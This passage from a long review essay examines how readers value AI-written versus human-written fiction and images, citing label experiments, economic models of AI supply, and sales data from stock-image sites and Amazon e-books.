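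The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. The average reader who saw the label gave it a lower rating than about 61 percent of the readers who thought Brown had written it did. But bids averaged around 18 cents in both groups and differed by only 0.2 cents. The time people offered to work differed by about two seconds. Reading time was around 2 percent shorter with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

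Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether they would have bid differently for the other kind of author, and about 37 percent said they would have paid more for human writing. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who thought Brown was the author, but their bids were no lower.

The experiment can't quite show that the penalty affects only ratings and not what people will pay. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to bids at that rate, bids would fall by only about 1.3 cents, and a sample of 654 people is too small to rule out a drop of that size. The results do rule out a large fall in what people will pay, at least for the second half of a story they have already started.

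Whether they would have started it is a separate question, as Abel and Johnson acknowledge. A shopper who sees "written by AI" on a cover can put the book back without reading any of it. The bids were also private, and some people may pay extra for human work partly so that others can see them do it.

In one of the 16 experiments, Raj and colleagues also tested willingness to pay, asking 864 people whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample by the same kind of author. The label made no significant difference, even among readers who were shown an AI with a name and a face and had liked its story less. Ten cents is a small sum, but the result agrees with Abel and Johnson's.

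Studies of music at the University of Dayton found a similar mismatch between stated preferences and ratings. When asked in the abstract, 88 percent of people said they preferred human music, but the gap in ratings between human and AI music vanished within a minute of listening. People were still 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse the AI music. People reveal something about themselves when they endorse music, so the penalty may last longer in what they recommend than in what they listen to alone.

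Labels also have little effect if readers don't notice or remember them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image, and labelled only some of the AI images. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter barely differed between the groups. Readers were poor at remembering where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real. The researchers could not control what readers believed, so some of this gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet and therefore suspected its photographs.

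The book trade reacts far more strongly than these readers do. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that authors have lost publishing deals or had books pulled from shelves after being accused of using AI. A 6 percent drop in ratings would hardly justify that. Publishers are presumably reacting to the concealment and the scandal as well as to what they expect readers to think of the prose.

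### Why the maker might matter

The simplest explanation is that readers expect machine writing to be bad, and this expectation lowers their opinion of it. Reading an article that praised AI's emotional abilities should have raised their expectations, but the penalty did not change. One article may not be enough to change people's minds. A better test would use people who knew they had enjoyed several machine-written novels.

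People may value a story more if they think someone worked hard on it. In three of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers thought the AI-labelled text had taken less effort, and the penalty for the label vanished or even reversed once the researchers adjusted statistically for this belief. But in those experiments the label lowered ratings of nearly every quality they asked about, including how meaningful and how profound the text was. A reader who dislikes a story may rate it lower on everything, including effort, so the adjustment can't show which judgment came first. The collaboration experiments are a better test. A person who writes a story with AI does at least some work, so if perceived effort explained the penalty, it should have been smaller for collaboration than for AI alone, but it wasn't.

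**Authenticity.** Perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in all 16 experiments that measured it. It also fits the collaboration result, because readers who know only that a machine helped can't tell which sentences the person wrote, and may doubt all of them. But this explanation comes close to restating the finding, because people who have just learned that a machine wrote a story may simply be repeating that label when they say whether the story is authentic.

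One explanation is that readers treat a story as something a person is trying to tell them, and look for what that person meant. In 1991, Gibbs, Kushner and Mills found that people understood the same metaphors faster and found them more meaningful when they thought famous poets had written them rather than a computer program. The poets' fame may explain part of the difference, but the result suggests that readers look harder for meaning when they believe someone intended it.

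Some of Abel and Johnson's smaller findings suggest the same thing. Readers who thought ChatGPT was the author were a quarter more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing, as though they were inferring what that author would want to happen. They were also 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a certain line. If this was because they read less closely, the label changed how they read as well as the score they gave, and better machine prose would not remove that kind of penalty.

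The account should apply most strongly to stories about personal experience, since a machine has had none. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* tested this by measuring how much empathy people felt for stories like their own. When the author was not disclosed, stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to the participant's own averaged 4.30 for empathy, against 3.96 for human stories. When the author was disclosed, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, too close to separate. Stories that ChatGPT had written in advance scored lower than human ones even without disclosure (3.83 against 4.01), and disclosure widened the gap (3.61 against 4.10). Disclosure lowered ChatGPT's score by about a quarter of a point in both cases. Yet people who knew that ChatGPT had written a story in response to theirs felt about as much empathy for it as for a true one,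 which is hard to explain if empathy depends on a real person having lived through the events.

**Achievement.** Philosophers had argued about much the same problem with forged paintings. In 1937 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren made a picture of Christ at Emmaus that leading experts accepted as a Vermeer. After he confessed in 1945, its admirers stopped admiring it, though the painting itself had not changed. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), Alfred Lessing argued that the picture was exactly as beautiful as before but lacked originality, because van Meegeren had copied a way of painting that Vermeer had already done the hard work of developing in the seventeenth century.

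Denis Dutton replied in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that beauty and achievement can't be separated so easily. He imagined a listener who is thrilled by a recording of very difficult piano music, then learns that the pianist played it at practice speed and engineers sped it up. The sounds are the same, but the listener had been admiring a feat that never happened. Dutton thought every work of art is partly a performance in this sense, so knowing how someone made it is part of understanding it. In his view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what its maker achieved.

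Il Foglio concluded from the Villanova study that the value people place on an author's life and labour is an "aesthetic prejudice". Lessing's argument supports this for judgements of beauty, but not for prizes, which honour achievement. If Dutton is right, the charge of prejudice fails more generally, and the Goncourt jurors were entitled to change their verdict on *C'était ça ou mourir* if they honestly came to believe that a machine had written most of it. An openly labelled machine novel is not a fraud on either argument, because nobody is misled about the achievement behind it.

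The achievement account predicts that the label should lower judgments of credit most. In Abel and Johnson's data, ratings of authenticity and of whether the story deserved a place in a top literary journal were indeed among those that fell furthest. But so were ratings of atmosphere, the feeling of being on the scene, which should depend only on the words. Either readers can't separate judgments of credit from judgments of the text, as Dutton would expect, or they give a machine's story lower ratings on any question that allows it.

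**Moral objection.** The poet and creative-writing lecturer Luke Kennard, quoted in Il Foglio, describes AI as code built on a vast database of stolen text. Many writers agree, but ordinary readers mention such reasons less often. Among Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81 percent said it was more meaningful, 64 percent cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33 percent (about 12 percent of all participants) had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Someone who objects on principle should refuse to pay, but the bids did not show this. However, the money came from a bonus provided by the researchers and none of it went to an AI company, so there was little to boycott. If this objection matters in real shops, paying the authors whose books trained the model might weaken it, but would not help if people object that AI work has no mind or achievement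 behind it.

**Group loyalty.** Readers might favor human writers out of loyalty to other humans. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues measured whether readers felt AI threatened their identity. This did not explain the penalty, although many other measures did. A milder kind of loyalty is still possible. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023) studied advertising and campaign texts. Compared with readers who saw no label, those who knew a human expert had written a text rated it higher, while those who knew AI had written it rated it about the same.

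The other experiments, by Sears and Weisberg and by Raj and colleagues, compared a human label with an AI label, so a gap between the two could be a penalty for AI or a bonus for people. If the gap is mostly a bonus, a seller loses little by disclosing AI use instead of saying nothing, but benefits from proving that a person made the work.

No single explanation fits all the results. Authenticity and the lack of a mind behind the work fit the ratings best, while moral objection and concern for writers' livelihoods have so far appeared mainly in what people say. Different people may also have different reasons. Readers who told Abel and Johnson that they valued human and AI writing equally showed almost no penalty, so the average probably combines a majority who hardly care with a minority who care a lot.

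### Is the penalty fading?

Attitudes could soften as people get used to AI, or harden as they get tired of it. Raj and colleagues still found the penalty in June 2024, more than a year after their first experiment. They also found no consistent difference in the penalty between people who knew AI tools well and people who didn't, and neither did Abel and Johnson in December 2024. If familiarity alone reduced the penalty, people who knew the tools well should already have shown less of it.

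Surveys of the German public show no sign that the preference is fading either. In *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, people preferred a human author on all 18 topics, and slightly more so in the second survey than in the first. They were more open to machine texts on impersonal subjects such as traffic and the weather than on culture or politics. Many answered "perhaps" or "no preference" and said they had never read an AI text, so they were predicting how they would react to one.

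Sears and Weisberg found a gap of 3 percent, about half the 6.2 percent average of the earlier experiments, but this doesn't show that the gap is shrinking, because the studies used different stories and questions. They also found that people with favourable views of AI gave higher marks to stories with the AI label. If such views spread, the penalty should shrink, though a run of scandals like the Goncourt affair could turn opinion against AI.

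Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when being familiar with AI meant having used a chatbot for questions and emails. Few participants can have knowingly finished and enjoyed a machine-written novel. A direct test would give new groups of readers the same stories with the same labels every year, and ask them to choose a book before reading any of it.

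## What does economic theory predict when the better product is also the cheaper one?

In most of the label experiments, the human and machine stories cost the reader the same, but in a shop the machine's story is likely to be much cheaper. Economists usually explain that a mediocre product can sell alongside a better one because it costs less. If the machine's novel is both better and cheaper, buyers would need another reason to choose the human one. The obvious possibility is that some readers value a novel more because a person wrote it.

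### Two novels and 10,000 readers

Suppose each reader buys one of two novels. The machine's novel costs $1, and a reader would pay up to $7 for it. The human's costs $5, and a reader would pay up to $6 for it, plus an extra amount, h, because a human wrote it. The machine's novel leaves the reader with a surplus of 7 − 1 = $6, and the human's leaves 6 − 5 + h. A reader therefore buys the human novel if h is more than $5. If h is spread evenly across readers from $0 to $10, half of them do. If the machine's novel improves so that readers would pay up to $9 for it, h has to exceed $7, and only 30 percent still buy the human novel.

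The author can respond by cutting her price to $4. She then sells to 40 percent of readers and takes in $16,000, slightly more than the $15,000 she would get at $5. Against the weaker machine, $5 was her best price and brought in $25,000. With no machine novel, she would have charged $8 and taken in $64,000. Most of her loss comes from the arrival of a cheap rival of roughly her own quality, and the rival's later improvement adds less.

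Now suppose she needs $20,000 to live on while she writes. She gives up, although 4,000 readers would rather pay $4 for her novel than $1 for the machine's better one. Their $16,000 would have left her $4,000 short, but even after paying it, they would together have got $8,000 more value from her novel than from the machine's. She can't collect that extra value from the readers who care most by charging everyone the same price, but she might through special editions or patronage.

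The result depends heavily on the assumption that h is evenly spread. Abel and Johnson's readers seemed more sharply divided, and in a divided market a few devoted readers can bring an author as much income as a larger number of mildly interested ones. If 80 percent of readers have an h of zero and the other 20 percent have an h of $10, the author facing the stronger machine can charge just under $8 to 2,000 people. She again takes about $16,000, though the average h has dropped from $5 to $2.

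*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best direct test of h in a working market. Its 1,025 participants acted as designers of small computer games, as buyers, or as both. The designers worked with an AI coding agent over three rounds, testing the game between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one message to the same agent and never tested the result. Buyers said what they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from.

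In the first study, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for the AI-designed games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones. Across the studies, AI games were worth 6.8 cents more when buyers did not know who had designed them, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The difference of 0.8 cents is the average h. It could easily be zero, but judging by its p-value, a premium of about six cents is also consistent with the data. An AI agent wrote the code even for the "human" games, and the designers were strangers to the buyers, as in most of the label experiments.

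Whatever its size, h helps the author only if readers can tell the books apart. If both novels appear under ordinary names, readers value each one equally for the chance that its author is human. These amounts cancel, so everyone compares $6 of surplus with $1, and nobody buys the human novel. If readers took a high price as a sign of a human author, the machine's publisher could also charge $5 and still offer the better book.

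### Thousands of new works

Lower production costs also change how many works there are. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) uses a standard formula for what a whole catalogue is worth to buyers. Each work has an average appeal, δ (delta), which each reader's own taste raises or lowers. Readers pick the work they like best or buy nothing. Total consumer surplus is then proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ), where ln is the natural logarithm, the sum covers all the works, and the 1 represents buying nothing. A work's sales are proportional to its e^δ, so a work with one more point of appeal sells about 2.7 times as much.

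The table starts with 1,000 human works at an appeal of −6 and adds 2,000 machine works, first weak and then strong.

| Catalogue | Σe^δ | Consumer surplus | Readers who buy a human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human works at −6 | 2.48 | 1.25 | 71% |
| With 2,000 machine works at −8 | 3.15 | 1.42 (up 14%) | 60% |
| With 2,000 machine works at −5 | 15.95 | 2.83 (up 127%) | 15% |

The weak machine works each sell about a seventh as much as a human one. Even 2,000 of them help readers only a little, and they cut human authors' sales by 16 percent. The strong ones help readers nine times as much and cut human authors' sales by nearly 80 percent. In this model, readers gain and human authors lose sales because readers find something they like better.

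The calculation assumes that all 1,000 human works remain available. If they disappeared because their authors could no longer make a living, surplus would fall only from 2.83 to 2.67, still more than double its initial level. The fall is small because the formula uses average appeal. Readers with a high h would lose much more than average.

Real works vary in appeal. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this by replacing 200,000 books, whose quality follows a bell curve, with a million books whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower. The typical book gets worse, but the 10,000th-best book improves from about 1.64 standard deviations above the old average to about 1.83, because there are five times as many books. Among the best few hundred, the larger number of books roughly offsets the lower average. Adding many mediocre machine works would therefore raise quality mostly below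 the top few hundred. If machine work is better on average than human work, quality rises at every rank.

The formula also counts each new title as another chance for readers to find a book that suits them, even if it is one of 2,000 near-identical romances. Reimers and Waldfogel correct for this with σ (sigma), which measures how closely books substitute for one another. They estimate that AI books added 9.8 percent to consumer surplus in 2025 if σ is 0.25, but only 3.2 percent if it is 0.75. Works from the same few models may well resemble one another more than human works do, and if so, σ should be higher.

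### A market with no middle

Under the entry formula, adding a work can never hurt buyers, however bad it is, because they can ignore it at no cost. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, drop that assumption. In their model a buyer's benefit from a work is

θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the work's quality, p is its price and θ (theta) is how much this buyer cares about quality. The last term is what they call information pollution, the trouble of finding anything among the machine output. D is the volume of AI work, β (beta) is how much the clutter bothers buyers, and η (eta) sets the scale. With β at 2 and η at 1, a volume of 1 costs each buyer 1.39 and a volume of 2 costs 2.20, so later additions do less harm than earlier ones. People who buy only human work pay this cost too.

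On the supply side, a person's costs rise with the square of quality, while AI can produce work very cheaply up to a fixed quality ceiling but not above it. Suppose AI can produce a story of quality 6.5 for $50, and a person needs $1,000 to write one of quality 7. The person's story is only slightly better, but it must earn $950 more to be equally profitable. Writers whose work would have been just above the ceiling therefore switch to AI or leave. Only those whose work is far above it can charge enough to keep writing by hand. The market splits into cheap AI work and expensive human work, with a gap between them that Zhang and Zhang call the "middle-class hollow".

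Zhang and Zhang also derive a condition under which cheaper AI makes society worse off. Lower costs bring lower prices but also more AI work and more clutter, and if β is above some threshold, the harm from clutter outweighs the savings. The simpler way to defend this condition is that every buyer bears the search cost, so if it is high enough, the total can exceed what buyers save. Zhang and Zhang instead attribute the loss to the buyers who care most about quality leaving the market. That can't be right in their model, because those buyers get the most out of any given work and so would be the last to leave.

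The model doesn't show that β is that high in reality. Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.0 in their simulation so that welfare would rise and then fall as AI spread. They also searched for settings in which some human creators survive, so the 18 percent survival rate is partly a result of that search. Even so, total welfare rises by 261 percent in their baseline comparison of the market before and after AI. Most of the AI's customers had previously bought nothing, and the share of consumers who buy human work falls only from 14.4 to 12.8 percent. Together with the accompanying price cut, that decline reduces human creators' revenue by 23 percent.

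That mild result depends on the ceiling on AI quality, which Zhang and Zhang put at 65 percent of human quality. Blind tests already cast doubt on such a low figure for short prose, and Conlon and Schwardmann's market is even harder to reconcile with it. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also did worse than the AI there. The AI's games did better at every level of the ranking except the lowest tenth, so no group of outstanding human designers exceeded an AI ceiling. Before seeing the AI's idea, though, amateurs predicted that their own game would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more.

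If the ceiling on AI quality rises above the best human work, the expensive human tier disappears along with the middle. Buyers in the model differ only in how much they care about quality, and those who care most now want the AI's work, which is also cheaper. A human tier can survive only if h is added to the model, and it would then serve people who care who made the work, whether or not they are the most demanding judges of it. A superb but anonymous ghostwriter, who would have been safe under Zhang and Zhang's assumptions, is very vulnerable in this case, while a middling novelist with a loyal following goes from vulnerable to safe.

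When AI work is better than human work, it is also harder to call the large volume of it pollution. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models a platform with fixed prices where searching takes effort, and buyers look at works at random and buy one if it is good enough. If AI work is worse than human work, it can make good works so hard to find that buyers leave and the market shrinks, although the extra variety may make up for that. If AI work is better, buyers find better works when they search, so more buyers come and the market grows.

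The effect on the remaining human artists then depends on whether AI's larger advantage is cost or quality. If it is cost, too many works enter the market and each is less likely to sell. If it is quality, works sell more often, but this is also when all the artists who don't use AI are most likely to leave the market.

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that no field of human creation disappears entirely. In its model, a platform needs a certain amount of content in each field and can get it from people or from AI, but AI's output depends on how much human work it has to learn from. The first few human works are extremely useful to the AI and later ones less so, so the platform always buys some human work.

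The platform may need very little human work, however. Suppose AI's output is 10 times the square root of the number of human stories, and the platform needs 200 stories. It buys 100 from people, and AI makes the other 100. If the multiplier is 199 instead of 10, one human story is enough. The economic model also assumes that AI needs a continuing supply of human work, but a trained AI can keep producing novels even if everyone stops writing. The argument is stronger for subjects where the world changes and someone has to find out what happened.

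### Who keeps the gains?

The machine's novel in the first example sold for $1, so most of its value went to readers. A seller with no close competitor would charge more. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a single platform that sells both human work and the output of an AI trained on it. Two human creators differ in quality and have styles at opposite ends of a range of tastes, with buyers spread between them. The AI tailors its work exactly to each buyer. Creators who don't earn enough to cover their costs leave and take their training data with them.

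The table shows one of their numerical examples for 1,000 buyers, in dollars. The better creator's work is worth up to $7, the other creator's up to $4, and the AI's $5.50. A human work is worth up to $10 less to buyers whose tastes are far from its style. Creators get 30 percent of the sales of their own work. In the last column, they also share 30 percent of the AI's sales as payment for training data.

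| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of human work | 550 | 398 | 75 |
| Buyers of AI work | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Price of human work | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Creators' income before costs | $454 | $419 | $1,667 |
| Consumer surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |

The platform gains most from AI, and buyers are worse off than before AI arrived. The platform charges $5.50 for AI work, exactly what the work is worth to buyers, so they get no surplus from it. The platform also raises the price of human work, because buyers put off by the increase now buy its AI work instead of leaving.

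Paying creators for training data makes them much better off and buyers even worse off. Without the payments, the weaker creator stays only if enough people buy her work, so the platform keeps the price of human work low. Once the payments cover her costs, the platform no longer needs her sales to keep her. It raises the price, everyone stops buying from her, and she only supplies training data. When the AI's quality reaches the better creator's, the same thing happens to him. Everyone then buys AI work, and consumer surplus falls to zero.

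Luo and colleagues measure surplus against what buyers could get elsewhere, for instance from a general-purpose chatbot, so a surplus of zero means only that buyers are no better off than if they had used the chatbot. If chatbots write good novels for a few cents, the platform has to match that offer, and buyers still do very well. How much of the gain buyers keep depends mostly on how good their next-best option is.

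Creators have bargaining power in this model because there are only two of them, and each supplies half the training data that makes the platform's AI worth paying for. A platform with a million contributors would lose very little if one left, so an individual author would have no bargaining power unless authors acted together or the law gave them some. Dividing the money equally can keep a creator on the platform even if her work adds little to the AI, whereas dividing it according to contribution may not.

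Middlemen may take a share as well. Ai and colleagues find that when the platform buys human work through a data broker instead of directly, both its revenue and total welfare fall. Creators learn from large public contracts what their work is worth to buyers, and the platform can no longer pay each of them a different price.

A platform could also support human work by paying extra for it. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models such a scheme and finds that no creator strictly prefers to work by hand. Some prefer AI, and the payment only makes the rest indifferent between the two methods.

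### Competition between AI suppliers

An AI monopoly would hurt readers but protect human authors, because it would keep the machine's novels expensive. In the two-novel example, suppose one company controls all novels by the stronger machine, which has a quality of 9, and can produce copies at no cost. If the company and the human author each set the most profitable price given the other's, the company charges $4.33 and the author $5.67. She sells to 57 percent of readers and brings in about $32,000. If rival AI companies push the machine's price down to $1, her revenue halves to $16,000, and the average reader's surplus rises from $6.27 to $8.80.

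Competition among suppliers of language models has grown. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of processing and producing text with these models has fallen about 600-fold since 2020. A common index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five. However, the price of the most capable models has shown almost no steady decline, because reasoning models cost far more than others. This hardly matters for a novel, since generating the text already costs so little. The price readers pay depends more on competition between publishers and between bookshops, and Amazon has more than two thirds of the world's e-book market.

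Cheaper novels do not necessarily mean lower profits for AI model providers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) studies firms that adapt one provider's model and sell the results. When these firms compete harder on quality, the provider always earns more, but stronger price competition can reduce its profit because the firms then spend less on fine-tuning. If AI novels compete mainly on quality, part of the money goes to the model provider.

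Whether a publisher can switch to a cheaper model also matters. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a firm that learns by using one developer's model, which gives that developer an advantage over later rivals. The developer is less able to keep the firm's business if the firm can apply its experience to another model. A publisher that has spent a year learning to get good chapters out of one model might accept a price rise, but not if its methods work just as well on another.

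More choice of models doesn't always help readers either. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example with two platforms, each offering one model, and two equally large groups of users. One platform's model gives the first group a quality of 0.90, and the other's gives the second group 0.80, so the average quality is 0.85. Then a new model that is good for both groups becomes available. Both platforms switch to it, and average quality falls to 0.84 because neither still offers its more specialised model.

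The drop is tiny, and Wei and colleagues built the example to show that it could happen. The drop also requires that users can reach models only through the platforms. A reader who could go directly to the old model would lose nothing.

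## What has happened in the markets for images and books?

Cheap AI work can enlarge a market, push people out of it, or do both. Researchers now have detailed sales evidence for two markets, stock images and e-books. On a large stock-image site, buyers quickly took up AI images, and human sellers lost about a third of their sales. On Amazon, AI has helped triple the number of new e-books. Most AI books have few readers, though, and findings differ on how much they have hurt human authors.

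### Stock images before and after AI

Stock-image sites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. An editor with an article about petrol prices might search for a picture of a woman filling up her car. The site that Goldberg and Lam studied offers almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of them, and the artist gets 33 percent of the price of each one a buyer uses.

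In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. For legal reasons it did not accept AI images of real brands, so they could appear in a search for "tennis ball" but not in one for "Starbucks".

Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market. They compared 1,445 terms that were open to AI with 395 brand terms that stayed closed, and subtracted the change in the closed markets from the change in the open ones. If uploads rose 10 percent in the closed markets and 50 percent in the open ones, they would attribute roughly 40 points of the rise to AI. The method assumes that without AI the two groups would have kept moving in parallel, as they had before the announcement. The groups differed in other ways, however. For example, 82 percent of new images sold in the brand markets, compared with only 24 percent in the others.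 Photographers who left the open markets may also have moved to the brand markets, which would exaggerate the gap, but a second comparison designed to limit this problem gave similar results.

Once the policy was in force, the number of artists active in a month was 88 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, while the number offering non-AI images was about 23 percent lower. The paper's introduction lists increases of 78 percent in new images and 39 percent in total sales, but these seem to be logarithmic coefficients (0.786 and 0.390) read directly as percentages, which understates large increases. The correct conversion gives increases of 119 percent in new images, which matches the paper's results section, and 48 percent in total sales. Sales of non-AI images fell 32 percent.

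The growth in total sales is less certain than the human sellers' loss. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed every sale came in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months, total sales grew only 13 percent, but non-AI sales still fell 34 percent.

### What the buyers knew and paid

The site required artists to label AI images, checked uploads with its own detection tools and suspended anyone it caught lying. Buyers could see the labels and filter by them. Every image cost the same, so buyers had no price reason to choose AI images. These sales therefore reflect informed preferences better than most market data does. If the AI label made images less appealing, the effect was too small to keep buyers away.

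The sales don't show which image a buyer would pick if offered one of each, because buyers had many more AI images to choose from. Stanford GSB's account of the research therefore goes slightly too far in saying that consumers chose AI images over human ones. Fixed prices also hide any premium for human work, since a buyer willing to pay double for a real photograph couldn't do so. An editor illustrating an article about petrol has less reason to care who made the picture than someone buying a painting for the living room.

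Some human sellers left before they faced much competition. In the first six months after the announcement, the number of artists offering non-AI images had already fallen 16 percent. Those who left may have expected AI to ruin their sales, or have been preparing to use it themselves. An artist who switches entirely to AI also counts as a lost non-AI seller, as Reimers and Waldfogel point out in the first version of their study of books. The share of artists who gave up selling images altogether may therefore be well below 23 percent.

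The images non-AI artists still uploaded were slightly more like those that had sold well in the past, which suggests that weaker sellers were most likely to leave. But some substantial sellers must have left too, because non-AI sales became concentrated among fewer artists.

### Niche subjects

Goldberg and Lam say that production in niche markets shifted almost completely to AI. Their results by market size, converted to percentages below, show that this happened because AI output grew so fast in small markets, defined as search terms with fewer than 374 images before AI arrived. Human output fell less in those markets than in large ones.

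| Change caused by AI | Small markets | Large markets |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +163% | +85% |
| New non-AI images | −13% | −25% |
| All sales | +63% | +35% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −23% | −38% |

A photographer has to pay for travel and models whether the subject is obscure or popular, but can expect fewer buyers for an obscure one, so many such pictures were not worth taking. AI removes most of the cost, so more of them get made, and the rise in sales suggests that buyers had wanted them all along. Popular subjects already had plenty of pictures, so AI images of them competed more directly with human ones.

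The share of new non-AI images that sold still fell more in small markets, by about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 in large markets.

Non-AI output fell 17 percent in markets for pictures of people and 23 percent in other markets. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in an image, which may be harder to provide when software has generated the face. This requirement did not keep AI out, as AI production grew faster in markets for pictures of people than in the others. The releases may have given photographers something extra to offer.

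Kim and Jin found that human artists' illustrations also received fewer bookmarks on Pixiv, a Japanese site where people share drawings, after an AI image generator launched. Illustrators who drew characters also popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. The illustrators most exposed to AI began drawing a wider range of characters and avoided the tags that AI images used. Artists on Pixiv were competing for attention rather than licence fees, so crowding out doesn't depend on one company's fixed prices.

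### Three times as many e-books

Amazon received about 100,000 new English-language e-books a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases of travel books rose ninefold, self-help fivefold and romance threefold, but releases in Amazon's "literature and fiction" category rose by only about a third.

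Reimers and Waldfogel ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through Pangram, an AI-text detector. The share of books with AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 30 percent in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent in 2025. A cruder estimate that doesn't use a detector is similar. If 100,000 of the 300,000 monthly releases would have appeared without AI, the other two thirds are due to AI.

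Few people read most of these books. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings as a stand-in, after checking it against sales estimates for older e-books. They project that an AI book will have 61 percent fewer ratings six years after release than a human book from the same category and month. One author had 456 titles in their data, which had 37 ratings in total.

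Most of the gap comes from which authors use AI. Those who had no earlier books, or whose earlier books were unsuccessful, were much more likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, those with AI text still did worse, but this gap was 35 to 40 percent as large as the overall one. The smaller gap also shrank each year from 2023 to 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this mainly to better technology, because an author's experience with AI made no clear difference.

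Authors who were already publishing before 2023 have released more books since then, and their output without AI has been stable, according to the latest version of Reimers and Waldfogel's study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026).

### Why the estimated benefit to readers shrank

Over several versions of the study, the estimate of how much AI adds to readers' consumer surplus fell sharply.

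| Version | Comparison | Gain in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Releases of 2023–25 against those of 2020–22 | 21% |
| January 2026 | The same, if output doubled or tripled | 24% or 53% |
| Summary, May 2026 | Releases of 2023–25 against those of 2020–22 | about 5% |
| Summary, May 2026 | The same, if output tripled | about 10% |
| Revision, May 2026 | All releases of 2025 against the human-written ones alone | 7% |
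| Latest | | "only modestly" |

The January headline estimate, a gain of "a quarter to a half", was for a hypothetical market in which publishing had long since settled at double or triple its old output. Reimers and Waldfogel could not yet tell AI books from human ones. They simulated the larger catalogue by drawing books at random from everything released between 2023 and 2025.

Suppose a catalogue has ten books, five of them written by people, and one of those five is a hit. Tripling the catalogue by random drawing gives about three human-written hits. But if AI caused the growth, nearly all of the twenty extra books should be AI books, and there should still be only one human-written hit. The January method therefore credited AI with popular books that people would have had to write.

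The May revision used Pangram to separate AI books from human-written ones. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number and popularity of human-written books had hardly changed since 2022, so they estimated how much readers would lose if only the AI books disappeared. The loss was less than half a percent for the books of 2023, about 3 percent for 2024 and 7 percent for 2025.

The new method doesn't explain the whole drop. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the study, still compares the two periods but puts the gain at actual volumes at 5 percent instead of 21. One likely reason is how the researchers handled new books. A novel released in late 2025 had had only weeks to collect ratings, so they projected its eventual total. The January version based this on about one month of growth, and the revision used two. A small error in the growth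 rate grows large when compounded over five or six years.

The 7 percent gain is relative to the value that readers get from one year's new releases. It would be much smaller relative to the value of all the books available to them, including those published earlier. Under the surplus formula, a 7 percent gain implies that AI books received about 12 percent of all use of 2025's releases, although they made up more than half of the titles.

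The latest abstract gives no percentage, and the title now says "usage" instead of "quality". "Usage" is more accurate, because the number of ratings measures how many people read a book, and a good novel by an unknown author may have very few ratings.

### Fourteen thousand self-published novels

A study of actual sales is less reassuring for authors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, tracked sales of the 14,419 self-published e-books mentioned earlier, whose full text they had run through Pangram. The books are romances, thrillers and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five big publishers supplied daily Amazon sales figures up to June 2026.

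Books with "substantial" AI text (more than 25 percent) made up 20 percent of the titles but only 12.1 percent of copies sold and 11.3 percent of revenue up to 90 days after release. On average, such a book sold about half as many copies as one with no AI text. Among the best-selling 5 percent of books, only one in ten had substantial AI text.

These books' share of the sample's sales has grown quickly, however, from almost none in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. They also made up 31 percent of the books newly entering their genre's top 25 within the sample. Their share of titles was rising too, so AI books do not necessarily sell as well as human ones now.

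Most of the books sell modestly, but a few have sold very well. Coral Hart reportedly sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 romances in one year, or about 250 copies each. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale and tries to add ten a week, though some have never sold a copy. The best-selling book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in a year, more than all of Hart's combined.

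### Did human authors earn less?

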